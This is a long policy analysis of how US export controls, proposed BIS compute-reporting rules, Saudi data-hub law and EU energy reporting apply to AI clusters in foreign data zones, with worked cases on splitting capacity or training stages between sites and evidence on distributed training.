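An exemption from the host's data-centre law removes any reporting duty under that law. The duty remains if the host has only promised not to enter the building, since the operator can file a report without admitting an inspector. The effect of immunity for data and communications is less clear, because a guest could argue that the number of chips in its hall is protected information that the host may not compel anyone to reveal.

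Estonia leases its space in Luxembourg inside a larger data centre. If that data centre counts as a colocation site under the EU scheme, which seems the natural classification, the company that runs the whole building must file the report, and Estonia is its customer. The regulation lets such an operator collect figures from its customers, if necessary through an anonymous internal system. Estonia might decline to supply any. But the operator has to measure energy use at the power supplies that feed the computing equipment, which it can do without touching a server, so Estonia's immunity would not stop its room from counting towards the building's total.

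A host state that wants to know about the machines in a zone can therefore put the duty to report on a landlord or power supplier outside the zone. Saudi Arabia would be well placed to do this. According to Al Tamimi & Company, the Kingdom would provide private hubs with the necessary resources under the draft. If these include electricity, some Saudi body will know how much each hub uses.

An EU country would find it harder than Saudi Arabia to waive such a duty. The Commission's regulation applies directly in every member state, so Ireland presumably could not exempt an American-law zone from it by agreement with the United States. The law behind it, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2023), exempts data centres that exclusively serve defence and civil protection. That exemption could cover an allied army's computing centre but not a commercial AI developer's.

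However, a rule that covers only data centres in a state's own territory does not apply to a hub abroad just because an agreement extends that state's law there. Suppose Ireland were the guest state of an extended hub near Riyadh, and the agreement applied all of Irish law there. Irish law would still not require the operator to file an energy report, because the data centre would not be in Ireland. It would do so only if the agreement deemed the hub to be Irish territory for this purpose.

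It is hardest to say what would happen to Saudi registration in an extended hub. According to Al Tamimi & Company's summary, operators remain under Saudi law outside the hub, which implies that they are at least partly exempt from it inside. The 2023 regulation also puts customer contracts under Saudi law, whereas Clyde & Co describe the operator's services in an extended hub as subject to the guest country's law. The two rules cannot both apply to the same contract, so the Kingdom would have to exempt extended hubs from at least that clause, and might find it simpler to exempt them from the whole regulation.

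### Five cases

Each of these cases involves a cluster of 2 × 10^20 OP/s in Saudi Arabia and a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, each twice the American threshold.

An American company's branch in an extended hub is part of a covered U.S. person, so the company reports both the cluster and the run to BIS, whatever the hub's legal status. The Saudi registration rules do not apply to the company if it uses the cluster only for its own models, but they might if it also sells computing time, subject to the doubt about extended hubs.

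If the same company's Saudi subsidiary holds the cluster, the subsidiary doesn't have to report it, because it is not a covered U.S. person. Whether the training run must be reported is less certain, and depends on who does the work. If engineers at the parent's California office choose the data, start the run and monitor it, the parent would struggle to deny that it was "conducting" the run, even if the subsidiary owns every chip. If the subsidiary's own staff do this work in Riyadh, nobody has to report the run to either government. The company can therefore avoid reporting through how it incorporates and staffs the subsidiary, without moving any chips.

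**A Saudi operator that serves American customers from a virtual hub** does not have to report the cluster to BIS, because it is a Saudi company. An American customer that trains a model there with 2 × 10^26 operations must report the run, because the duty has no condition about whose chips are used. Customers that only run finished models have nothing to report. The operator stays under Saudi law for everything except customer content, so it would need a cloud registration and perhaps a data centre registration.

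**The French government's private hub.** France is not a covered U.S. person and does not offer services to others, so neither the American nor the Saudi rules would apply to it even without the hub's immunities. French law governs the hub, but the EU's AI Act requires notice of models rather than clusters, and only if someone places the model on the European market. If an American contractor built the cluster, the contractor might be "developing" one and have to tell BIS. The hub's immunities could not prevent this, because Saudi Arabia grants them and they do not bind the United States.

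An American developer may rent from a French company that runs an extended hub with France as the guest state. The French company owes BIS no report on the cluster, but the developer must report its training run to BIS, so that report goes to a country that is neither guest nor host. Whether the developer must also report the cluster depends on whether renting amounts to "coming into possession" of it. A customer that sends jobs over the internet and shares the machines with others surely does not possess them, but one that leases the entire hall for two years and sends its own staff to run it may well do so, much as a tenant possesses a flat that someone else owns.

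In the table, "text" means the wording of the American proposal or of published accounts of the Saudi registration rules settles the answer. "Inference" means the answer depends on an omission, an undefined word or a summary of the draft hub law. Even the "text" answers about the United States are based on a rule that BIS never finalized.

| Case | Cluster report to the US | Run report to the US | Saudi registration | Who receives a compute report |
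|---|---|---|---|---|
| American branch, extended hub | Yes (text) | Yes (text) | No if for own use (text); unclear if it sells capacity (inference) | Guest state |
| Its Saudi subsidiary, same hub | No (inference) | Only if the parent conducts the run (inference) | As above | Neither, or guest state for the run |
| Saudi operator, virtual hub, American customers | No (text) | Yes, from a customer whose run is over the threshold (text) | Yes (inference) | Neither for the cluster; the customer's state for the run |
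| French government, private hub | No, unless an American contractor develops it (inference) | No (text) | No (text) | Neither |
| American developer renting from a French operator, extended hub | Not from the operator (text); from the developer only if it possesses the cluster (inference) | Yes (text) | Unclear (inference) | Usually neither for the cluster; a third state for the run |

No row has "both", because Saudi Arabia has no compute-reporting rule. Suppose it adopted one that covered every cluster on its territory above 10^20 OP/s and did not waive it in hubs. The American branch would then report its cluster to both governments, while the subsidiary, the Saudi operator and the French operator would report theirs to Saudi Arabia alone. The private hub would probably claim immunity, and Saudi Arabia would have to rely on information from the electricity supplier. The Saudi rule would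 therefore cover the three commercial clusters that the American proposal is likely to miss. But a government that is trying to attract foreign AI companies may prefer to waive the duty and advertise the waiver.

The American duty to report training runs works better across these cases than the duty to report clusters, because it applies to the developer whichever machines it uses. In three of the five cases, the US government would definitely receive a report of a large run by an American company, and BIS could then ask where the run took place. BIS would learn nothing about a cluster on which nobody from the United States had carried out a run that large.

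## Reports owed to the state that supplies the chips

A Saudi operator that owes BIS no report on its cluster may still need a BIS licence for the chips inside it. American companies such as Nvidia design most of the fastest AI chips. US export controls continue to apply to a controlled chip after it leaves the United States, and they also cover many chips that have never been there. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS controls advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and Morrison Foerster note that the rule still applies to these chips worldwide.

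The controls cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, including changes of user or use. A zone agreement between two other states cannot waive these controls, because it does not change US law. The licence requirement also depends on where the chips physically are, so chips sent to a French-law hub near Riyadh count as going to Saudi Arabia. France could ask BIS to treat the hub as French soil, but BIS would have little reason to agree, since that would not make the chips any harder to divert.

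BIS can attach conditions to the supply of advanced chips, including a requirement to report, so it can require reports even from operators that no American reporting rule would bind. Access to these chips is a critical factor for data centres outside the United States, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

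The United States came closest to tracking advanced chips worldwide with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions that depended on the country and the buyer. Eighteen close allies would have faced few limits, while most other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, would each have had a cap on chips.

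The rule stated the caps in total processing performance, or TPP, the usual unit in chip controls. A chip's TPP is its dense speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If different precisions give different results, the highest counts. For an H100 at 8 bits,

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800,

and the 16-bit figures give practically the same answer. TPP therefore avoids much of the dispute about precision that would have troubled the cluster threshold of 10^20 OP/s.

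Each capped country could receive a basic allowance of 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. At 8 bits, that is 9.9 × 10^19 OP/s, so the entire allowance would have fallen just short of the threshold for one reportable cluster.

Larger projects would have depended on validated end users, companies that BIS approves in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) had created a version of this status for data centres a few months earlier. Exporters could ship to an approved data centre under one general authorisation instead of many separate licences (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The host country also had to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure". It would be awkward for Saudi Arabia to promise this about a private hub, which its officials could not normally inspect.

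The Diffusion Rule divided this status in two, according to an article at JD Supra. Companies headquartered in the most trusted countries could become universal validated end users and build in most of the world outside Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo. Companies from most other countries could become national validated end users. According to the White House's summary at the time, a national user was limited to about 320,000 advanced chips over two years, while a universal user could place up to 7 per cent of its worldwide AI computing capacity in any one capped country. An American cloud company could thus have built a very large cluster in a Saudi extended hub without using up the Saudi cap.

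Both kinds of user would have accepted further obligations in return, including regular reports to BIS. JD Supra also describes a duty to notify BIS before some shipments of 3.2 million TPP or more, only about 200 H100s. Together, the licences, notifications and users' reports would have given BIS some record of nearly every large lawful shipment in the world.

The rule also controlled the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including models trained abroad on controlled chips. A developer that trained such a model in a Saudi hub might have needed a licence to send the weights elsewhere. It was unusual for an export control to depend on the size of a training run, and this one would have applied to the weights even if nobody had to report the run.

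None of this went into operation. In May 2025, two days before most companies would have had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and American allies.

BIS went on enforcing an older licence requirement based on the buyer's nationality. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, even if the company receives them elsewhere (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026). BIS repeated this in guidance on 31 May 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The guidance left some doubt about whether BIS would enforce the licence requirement for a Saudi buyer with no Chinese owner, because it described the non-enforcement policy as covering licence requirements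 based on destination. In practice, the Commerce Department had continued to approve the big Gulf purchases individually.

### The approvals for Humain and G42

The best-known of these approvals went to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and to G42 in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. The announcement did not set out those requirements, which could range from a yearly count of chips to a list of every customer. They may not cover training runs.

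The number of chips is informative on its own. The GB300 belongs to the same generation as the B300 chips in Epoch AI's data, where 22,500 chips equal about 57,000 H100s. At that rate,

35,000 × (57,000 ÷ 22,500) ≈ 89,000 H100-equivalents,

or about 1.75 × 10^20 OP/s. Each company could therefore build a cluster well above the old American threshold if it put all its chips on one fast network. At a third of its theoretical peak, that cluster would finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 20 days.

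Neither company would have had to report such a cluster under the 2024 proposal, but BIS still learned of the planned purchases before the chips arrived.

An approval caps how many chips one buyer can receive, though, and does not show how many are at a given site. For example, Epoch AI projected the capacity of OpenAI's Stargate site in the Emirates at about five times the cluster threshold, which would take roughly 100,000 GB300s. If the site has reached that size, G42's announced allowance can account for only about a third of it. The rest would have to come under other approvals, perhaps for other companies, and working out the total would require all of them.

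### Which destinations need a licence now

The Commerce Department formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule with the identifier RIN 0694-AK50, also put back a licence requirement based on destination. (Anyone searching the text should know that it uses "Super Intelligence" and "SI" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence" and "AI", to comply with an executive order.)

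According to Morrison Foerster, the rule restores the earlier requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 in the US export regulations. Roughly, D:1 contains countries of national-security concern, D:4 countries of concern over missile technology, and D:5 countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the requirement when it revised the previous year's chip controls.

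Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain are all in D:4. Advanced chips for a hub near Riyadh, one of G42's digital embassies in Abu Dhabi or a Bahraini cloud centre therefore need an American licence, whichever country's law governs the building. Luxembourg is in none of the three groups. BIS can move countries between groups, so an exporter should check the current list.

The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. Under an exclusion for these five countries, no licence is needed if the chips are for a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States, provided that "certain reporting requirements" are met. Morrison Foerster say that the exporter, reexporter or transferor makes the report, rather than the recipient.

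BIS ties the exclusion to those five countries, so an American company cannot use it for a Saudi hub. The treatment of subsidiaries is also quite different from the 2024 reporting proposal, as three versions of the same project illustrate:

| Who receives the chips | Cluster report under the 2024 proposal | Under the November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Riyadh branch of a Delaware company | Yes | Licence |
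| Saudi subsidiary of that company | Probably not | Licence |
| Malaysian subsidiary of that company | Probably not | No licence, but the exporter reports |

Setting up a subsidiary abroad does not help the company under the November rule, because BIS considers the subsidiary's ultimate parent or the chips' destination.

The reports on American companies' chips in Malaysia are the closest that current American rules come to compute reporting. A report that accompanies a sale should show what went to whom, and BIS could add up the sales to estimate how many chips the recipient has. But an American company that received all its chips before 19 November 2026 has no new transaction to report, even if it connects them into a much larger cluster.

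### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

The rule's most novel part applies to data centres anywhere in the world. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that export controls did not cover renting out computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company that could not import an H100 could rent one in Malaysia or the Gulf.

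Under the new § 744.24, a supplier needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they are for a data centre that will give "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by asking no questions. BIS will consider applications case by case.

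"Significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP, or about 758 H100s. At 8 bits, that is 1.5 × 10^18 OP/s, about 1/67 of the old cluster threshold. Based on NVIDIA's published speeds, a Rubin chip has 140,000 TPP, so 86 of them, a little more than one rack, would exceed the 12 million threshold.

Whether the rule applies depends on the computing power available to these customers, regardless of the data centre's size. The 60,000 H100s in the earlier examples have about 950 million TPP. § 744.24 does not apply if the operator rents them all to Saudi companies, but it does if the operator rents 800 of them to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Riyadh. Those 800 chips would take about five years to perform 10^26 operations at 40 per cent of their 8-bit peak, so BIS has set the limit far below what a customer would need for a frontier training run.

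A later change of customer can also require a licence. Suppose the operator bought all 60,000 chips lawfully for Saudi customers and rented the 800 to the Chinese subsidiary a year later. BIS writes that the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must then obtain a licence. This applies even though the chips have not moved. A supplier also cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign-made server, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply, according to Morrison Foerster.

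A customer's access to chips is added up across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in a Saudi hub and 400 more at the operator's ordinary site in Jeddah, each set has about 6.3 million TPP and the two together have about 12.7 million. The operator needs a licence if the two sites are linked in this sense, even though only one of them is in the hub.

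The rule is less clear on how to add up separate customers. BIS refers in one place to computing power for "companies" and in another to power for "an entity". Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s. Together they are over the limit, though neither is alone. The word "aggregate" and the rule's aim both favour adding them, but an operator could reasonably argue from the singular "an entity" that each should be counted separately. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of aggregation, and BIS may well have to clarify whether separate customers are added together.

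Commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, are also exempt. The exemption applies only if the computing power is used exclusively for that purpose and the company meets reporting requirements, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). BIS might therefore receive a report about a Chinese retailer's use of a Gulf data centre but none about a Saudi laboratory using fifty times as many chips.

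To comply, an operator has to find out who ultimately owns each large customer. A virtual hub should not prevent this, since the customer's identity and the number of chips it rents are in the operator's own records, not in customer content. China could still forbid its companies from answering questions about their owners. The operator would then have to choose between keeping the customer and keeping its own supply of chips.

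Host states also have a reason to care, because BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a worse status in the export regulations. A host that cited the guest's immunities to keep American investigators out of a hub might face these penalties even if the zone agreement gave it the right to do so.

### When the rule takes effect

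The rule took effect when it was published on 19 November 2026, and a supplier that sends chips to a covered data centre after that date generally needs a licence first. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described more lenient timing, writing that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to obtain licences.

The 90-day period applies to data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies before publication. They must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Shipments already on their way have a separate, conditional 30-day period, which ends on 21 December according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), presumably because the thirtieth day is a Saturday.

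Johnson also describes the restricted data centres as being in arms-embargoed countries. The rule's text applies to data centres "wherever located" and depends on where the customer is headquartered. It therefore covers a Saudi hub, which Johnson's description would exclude.

It is less clear what happens to an existing data centre that misses the February date. BIS warns that it will "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like losing access to new chips than being penalised for using old ones. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's assertions about past arrangements contestable, and the opinions of 2009 and 2014 would help an operator that had relied on them. An operator might risk missing the date if it has no plans to expand, but probably not if it hopes to buy Rubin chips next year.

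### What BIS can learn from a licence

A licence application usually identifies the chips, their number, the buyer, the recipient, the end user and the intended use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can ask for more. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which covers sales to China and Macau, requires applicants to list certain customers who would use the chips remotely. BIS could put a similar condition in a licence for a Saudi hub.

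The reporting scheme of 2023 and 2024 was after different information, and the two overlap only in part.

| Information | Reporting scheme, 2023–24 | Chip licence |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | If BIS asked | Yes, for each licence |
| Total capacity of the cluster | Yes, under the 2023 order | Only by adding up licences |
| Location | Yes, under the 2023 order | Recipient's or end user's address |
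| Customers | Not from the cluster's owner | Sometimes |
| Planned training runs | Yes, six months ahead | No, unless a condition requires it |
| Results of safety tests | Yes | No |
| Clusters of foreign companies | Only under the wording of the 2023 order | Yes, if the chips need a licence |
| Clusters of non-American chips | Yes | Rarely |

BIS gets the licence information early because the supplier has to apply before it ships. But the information can go out of date, since licences normally last four years and a buyer may take only some of the chips it is allowed in that time. If three Saudi companies each obtain 20,000 H100s and install them on the same campus, the licence applications do not show whether fast links join the chips into one cluster.

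BIS cannot learn from an ordinary licence application when a training run will begin, how long it will last or what the model can do. Humain could carry out several training runs of 10^26 operations a year on its approved chips, and BIS could not tell from the licence file whether the chips were being used for those runs or to answer customers' questions. BIS could fix this without a new statute by requiring notice of large runs as a licence condition. Whether it has done so for Humain or G42 is not public.

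The guest and host states would not usually learn anything from the file either. American law generally keeps licence applications confidential, so Saudi Arabia would have to get the figures from the operator or persuade Washington to share them.

### Chips that no licence covers

A large cluster could be built in a zone outside the countries on the licensing lists without anyone applying to BIS for a license. If a French company built one in Luxembourg with Nvidia chips, neither the destination nor the buyer would trigger the license requirement, and § 744.24 would apply only if Chinese companies used enough of the cluster. The Diffusion Rule would have given BIS more information about such a project. For now, BIS learns far more about a hub near Riyadh than it would about the same hub in Europe.

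These reports necessarily omit smuggled chips. AIAIAI.FYI reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If they were all H100s, that would be roughly 1.2 million chips, or 23 times the cluster threshold. This is one firm's estimate, and the true mix of chips is unknown, but even a tenth of that amount would be enough for two reportable clusters.

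Some host states keep their own records. According to EconoTimes, Malaysia has required permits since July 2025 for high-performance American chips that leave or pass through the country. Its trade ministry was recently checking whether one importer's chips had been lawfully re-exported. The permits help trace chips that leave or pass through Malaysia, but would not reveal a cluster whose chips stay there.

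Non-American chips are, in principle, the largest gap. The United States claims authority over some of them, and warned companies in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate its export controls, because Huawei may have had them made with American technology. An operator that installs them anyway is very unlikely to apply to BIS for a licence. Such chips can already make a reportable cluster, since Huawei's site in Wuhu is about twice the cluster threshold. If Huawei supplied a similar cluster to a Saudi hub, with a Saudi operator and no American customers, the United States would have neither a licence file nor a report, and would have to find the cluster by other means.

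## Dividing capacity between a zone and domestic sites

In every example so far, the cluster has been in one place. A company with a data centre at home and a hall in a data zone can choose how many chips to put in each, and that choice can determine whether anyone has to report them. A regulator can test a draft rule for this effect by splitting the 60,000 H100 chips from the earlier example between the two sites, then changing one fact at a time.

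In the base case, a Delaware company keeps 30,000 of the chips in Virginia, and its Riyadh branch holds the other 30,000 in an extended hub under American law. Suppose again that the 2024 American proposal is in force and that Saudi Arabia has enacted its draft law. No link between the two sites is faster than 300 Gbit/s.

### Thirty thousand chips at each site

At 8-bit precision, each half has a capacity of

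30,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 ≈ 5.9 × 10^19 OP/s,

which is 41 per cent below the cluster threshold. In one building, the same chips made a reportable cluster of 1.19 × 10^20 OP/s. The proposed rule in the Federal Register has no provision for adding a company's separate clusters together, so the company now has no cluster to report.

The split doesn't have to be equal. If the company moved only 9,500 chips to Riyadh, the 50,500 left in Virginia would fall just below the threshold. But two sites can only keep a cluster under the threshold if its total capacity is no more than about twice that level. Colossus 2, at 29 times the threshold, would need at least 30 separate sites. Splitting therefore matters most for clusters slightly over the threshold, and a regulator who mainly wants to follow the few largest projects loses little from it.

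The run threshold is harder to avoid by splitting capacity than the cluster threshold is. If the two sites train one model together without losing speed, they pass 10^26 operations in about 49 days, the same as in one building. The company still has to notify BIS, because the duty to report a run doesn't depend on where the chips are or whether they form a cluster.

However, BIS receives no report on chips that the company uses only for smaller runs. The company could train one model after another on all 60,000 chips, stopping each at 9 × 10^25 operations after about 44 days, and never have to report. Under the cluster duty, BIS would have learned that the capacity existed, however the company used it.

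The host state has the same difficulty. Suppose Saudi Arabia applied its own cluster rule inside the hub, with a threshold of 10^20 OP/s. Only 5.9 × 10^19 OP/s would be on its territory, so it wouldn't receive a report either. Rules with much lower limits avoid this problem. Each half draws about 38 megawatts before cooling, 76 times the EU's threshold for energy reporting. The Riyadh half would also need an American export licence, so BIS would know about those chips, though not about the ones in Virginia.

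The results change as follows when one fact changes:

| Arrangement | Cluster report to BIS | Report to BIS of a joint run over 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| All 60,000 chips in Virginia | Yes | Yes |
| Half with the Riyadh branch, no fast link | No | Yes |
| Half with a Saudi subsidiary, no fast link | No | Yes, if the parent conducts the run or shares in it |
| Half with the branch, different training stages at each site | No | Unclear |
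| Half with the branch, 400 Gbit/s link | Probably | Yes |

### Two owners

If a Saudi subsidiary owns the Riyadh half, nobody reports a cluster. Each half is too small, and the subsidiary is probably not a covered U.S. person anyway. A rule that only required American companies to add up their own clusters would still leave out the subsidiary's chips.

Using a second owner's chips makes it harder to avoid reporting a run than a cluster, because the run threshold applies to all the operations the run uses, not to each participant's share. If the parent's engineers in Virginia control the whole job, the parent has conducted a run of more than 10^26 operations, even though the subsidiary's chips performed half of them. If each company's staff manage their own half, the better reading is still that there is one run, which the parent helped to conduct, because both halves adjust the same model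 and the proposal defines a run as a process by which "an AI model" learns. The parent could argue, however, that it conducted only 5 × 10^25 operations.

Two unrelated companies, one American and one Saudi, could also pool 30,000 chips each. The proposal defines a company to include "any other organized group of persons", which seems to cover a consortium. That definition probably doesn't help BIS much, because a covered U.S. person that is not an individual must be organised under American law, and an informal consortium may not be organised under any country's law. BIS would have to rely on the American member's duty to report a run that it helps conduct.

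The reporting gap is wider when the developer is foreign. Suppose a French company rents 30,000 chips from a cloud provider in Virginia and 30,000 from a Saudi operator in a hub, and trains one model on both. The French company is not a covered U.S. person, and each provider sees about 5 × 10^25 operations on a cluster below the threshold. The cloud-provider reports planned under the 2023 order would not have captured the run, because the American provider's cluster and its share of the run would both have been too small. If the French company sells the model in Europe, the European Commission should still learn of it, because the EU's reporting duty depends on the developer's total training compute.

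*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses the term "compute structuring" for a developer splitting a run among several cloud providers to escape oversight. It suggests that a provider might detect this from how much data a group of chips exchanges with outside addresses, but that detection will be difficult unless providers share information. In the French example, the two providers would be in different countries and might be subject to different confidentiality laws.

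Kryś and colleagues also separate distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from decentralised training, in which volunteers contribute chips with no central body in charge. The proposal works reasonably well for distributed training because somebody is clearly conducting the run. It is hard to say who is conducting a fully decentralised run, so the rule, read literally, might require a report from every American who contributed a chip, or from none of them.

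Public projects that split training between sites are still far too small to reach the American reporting threshold for training runs. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, identifies Covenant-72B as the largest published run based on DiLoCo, a method for training over slow links. The model has 72.7 billion parameters, and training it took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 1/200 of the threshold.

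### Different stages at different sites

The company could also keep each stage of training at a single site. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, an account of two linked data centres, lists pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, evaluation and synthetic data generation as separate parts of the work, each with its own requirements. A developer might therefore have good technical reasons to run them on different machines.

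Take the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example and ignore its synthetic data. Pre-training takes 7.2 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning takes 3.2 × 10^25, or 1.04 × 10^26 together. With 30,000 chips at each site and 40 per cent utilisation, pre-training in Virginia takes about 70 days and reinforcement learning in Riyadh takes at least 31. (It would probably take longer, because chips tend to have lower utilisation when a model is generating text.)

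The sites need very little bandwidth between them for this. The company sends the weights to Riyadh once, when pre-training ends. At two bytes per parameter, they come to two terabytes, which a 10 Gbit/s connection can carry in 27 minutes. This kind of split therefore hardly depends on whether distant sites can train together, and any company with two sites could manage it today.

On a literal reading of the federal proposal, each stage was already a separate run below the threshold. Moving one stage abroad strengthens that reading because the two stages now have different machines, dates and perhaps staff.

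The company can also divide reinforcement learning. If Riyadh handles only the model's attempts at tasks, the total in Virginia is 8.4 × 10^25, and the Riyadh operator can truthfully say that its chips are only running a model. Small projects already do this. For INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, the start-up Prime Intellect had more than 800 separate machines or groups of machines generate attempts, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). These machines used four times as much computation as those that updated the model.

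California's law adds the training stages together, so the model is over the threshold wherever the developer does the work. The outcome is less certain if a subsidiary carries out the reinforcement learning, because whether a company is a frontier developer depends on the computing power it used itself. The parent used 7.2 × 10^25 operations and the subsidiary 3.2 × 10^25, so each could claim to be below the limit. However, a court might well treat a subsidiary that follows its parent's instructions as part of the same developer.

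The split gives no advantage under EU law. Pre-training alone uses seven times the threshold compute, and the subsidiary would probably count as a provider too under the Commission's guidelines, because its 3.2 × 10^25 operations are more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

### A fast link between the sites

If the company connects Virginia and Riyadh at 400 Gbit/s, the two halves may again form one cluster of 1.19 × 10^20 OP/s, because the 2024 proposal had no single-site condition. The company would then have to report the cluster unless it could show that an intercontinental cable is not "data center networking".

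If a Saudi subsidiary owned the Riyadh half, the cluster would have two owners, and the proposal doesn't specify whether owning half of a cluster counts as possessing it. If the parent's engineers had planned the link, BIS would do better to argue that the parent was "developing" the cluster.

The link test fits poorly with how sites actually train together. In the usual method, data parallelism, each site holds a copy of the model and works through its own share of a batch of text. The sites then exchange the corrections they have calculated, so that both copies stay the same. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* has figures that allow a rough check for the trillion-parameter model. Each exchange moves about 16 bits per parameter, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits in all, and a large recent model used batches of up to 63 million tokens. The 60,000 chips process four million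 tokens a second, so

time to process a batch = 63 million ÷ 4 million ≈ 16 seconds,
time to exchange corrections = 1.6 × 10^13 ÷ (4 × 10^11) = 40 seconds.

Even if the chips could keep calculating throughout the exchange, each step would take 40 seconds instead of 16, and the run would last about 120 days. The 30,000 chips in Virginia could finish it on their own in 97 days. The link would legally make the two halves a cluster, but the company would be better off not using it for this run.

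To keep each exchange within 5 per cent of the processing time, the company would need more than 20 Tbit/s, at least 50 times the speed of the link in the example. Such a link would be expensive but plausible. Epoch AI gives the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, as 200 Tbit/s.

The test can also make the opposite error, because newer training methods work over much slower links. A company using one of these methods could train a single model at both sites over a connection that the proposal would ignore. Experimental evidence is needed to judge how far this is possible at a reportable size.

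### Can distant sites train one model?

The early work used small models. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each site train its own copy of a model for many steps before the sites exchange updates. According to Epoch AI, it worked with up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cut communication 500-fold with a small loss of performance. Prime Intellect then used the method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, using chips on different continents. That run took 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the American threshold.

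Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is closer to the example. NVIDIA trained one large model in two American cities. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains across several buildings. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a Google run over much slower links. Epoch AI has calculated what a run far larger than any of these would need.

| Source | Size | Distance and links | Loss |
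|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 340 billion parameters; 3,072 chips | Two sites about 1,000 km apart; 21 ms round trip | Less than 4% of speed |
| Li and colleagues | About 100,000 chips | Several buildings, probably tens of km apart | No figure, but high utilisation |
| Douillard | 12 billion parameters | Four US regions; 2–5 Gbit/s | No figure for this run |
| Epoch AI (calculation) | 72 trillion parameters; about 3.7 million chips | 23 sites on 4,800 km of fibre | At most about 5% more time |

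NVIDIA's test is the nearest match because it split the chips equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. Utilisation fell from 51 per cent at one site to 49 per cent at two. With the same proportional loss, the 60,000-chip example would pass 10^26 operations in about 51 days instead of 49. But NVIDIA used a twentieth as many chips, and Riyadh is roughly 11,000 km from Virginia. At that distance, a signal in fibre takes at least 55 milliseconds each way.

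Meta has trained across buildings with this many chips since Llama 4, but not over this distance. About 11 per cent of the data traffic passes between buildings. Li and colleagues also tested longer links and lower bandwidths, using smaller models and simulations. The best way to divide the work depended on the model. At very low bandwidth, data parallelism was 28 per cent faster for an ordinary model with 17 billion parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts, putting different layers in different buildings was 49 per cent faster. A regulator therefore can't tell from distance and bandwidth alone whether two sites could work together. The longest delay Li and colleagues simulated was one millisecond, far less than the delay between Virginia and Riyadh.

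Google's results matter most for the link test. In a simulation with eight data centres, ordinary data parallelism needed 198 Gbit/s and the new method needed 0.84 Gbit/s. Both figures are below the 300 Gbit/s in the proposal, so the proposal might have treated the eight data centres as separate clusters under either method. The models did about equally well on standard tests, averaging 64.1 per cent with the new method and 64.4 per cent with ordinary data parallelism.

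Google has published results for this method only on fairly small models. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, found comparable quality for ordinary models of up to nine billion parameters. One of their larger experiments trained a five-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10^22 operations. A run at the American threshold would be more than 3,000 times larger. The paper reports that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, which makes success at larger sizes more likely but doesn't demonstrate it.

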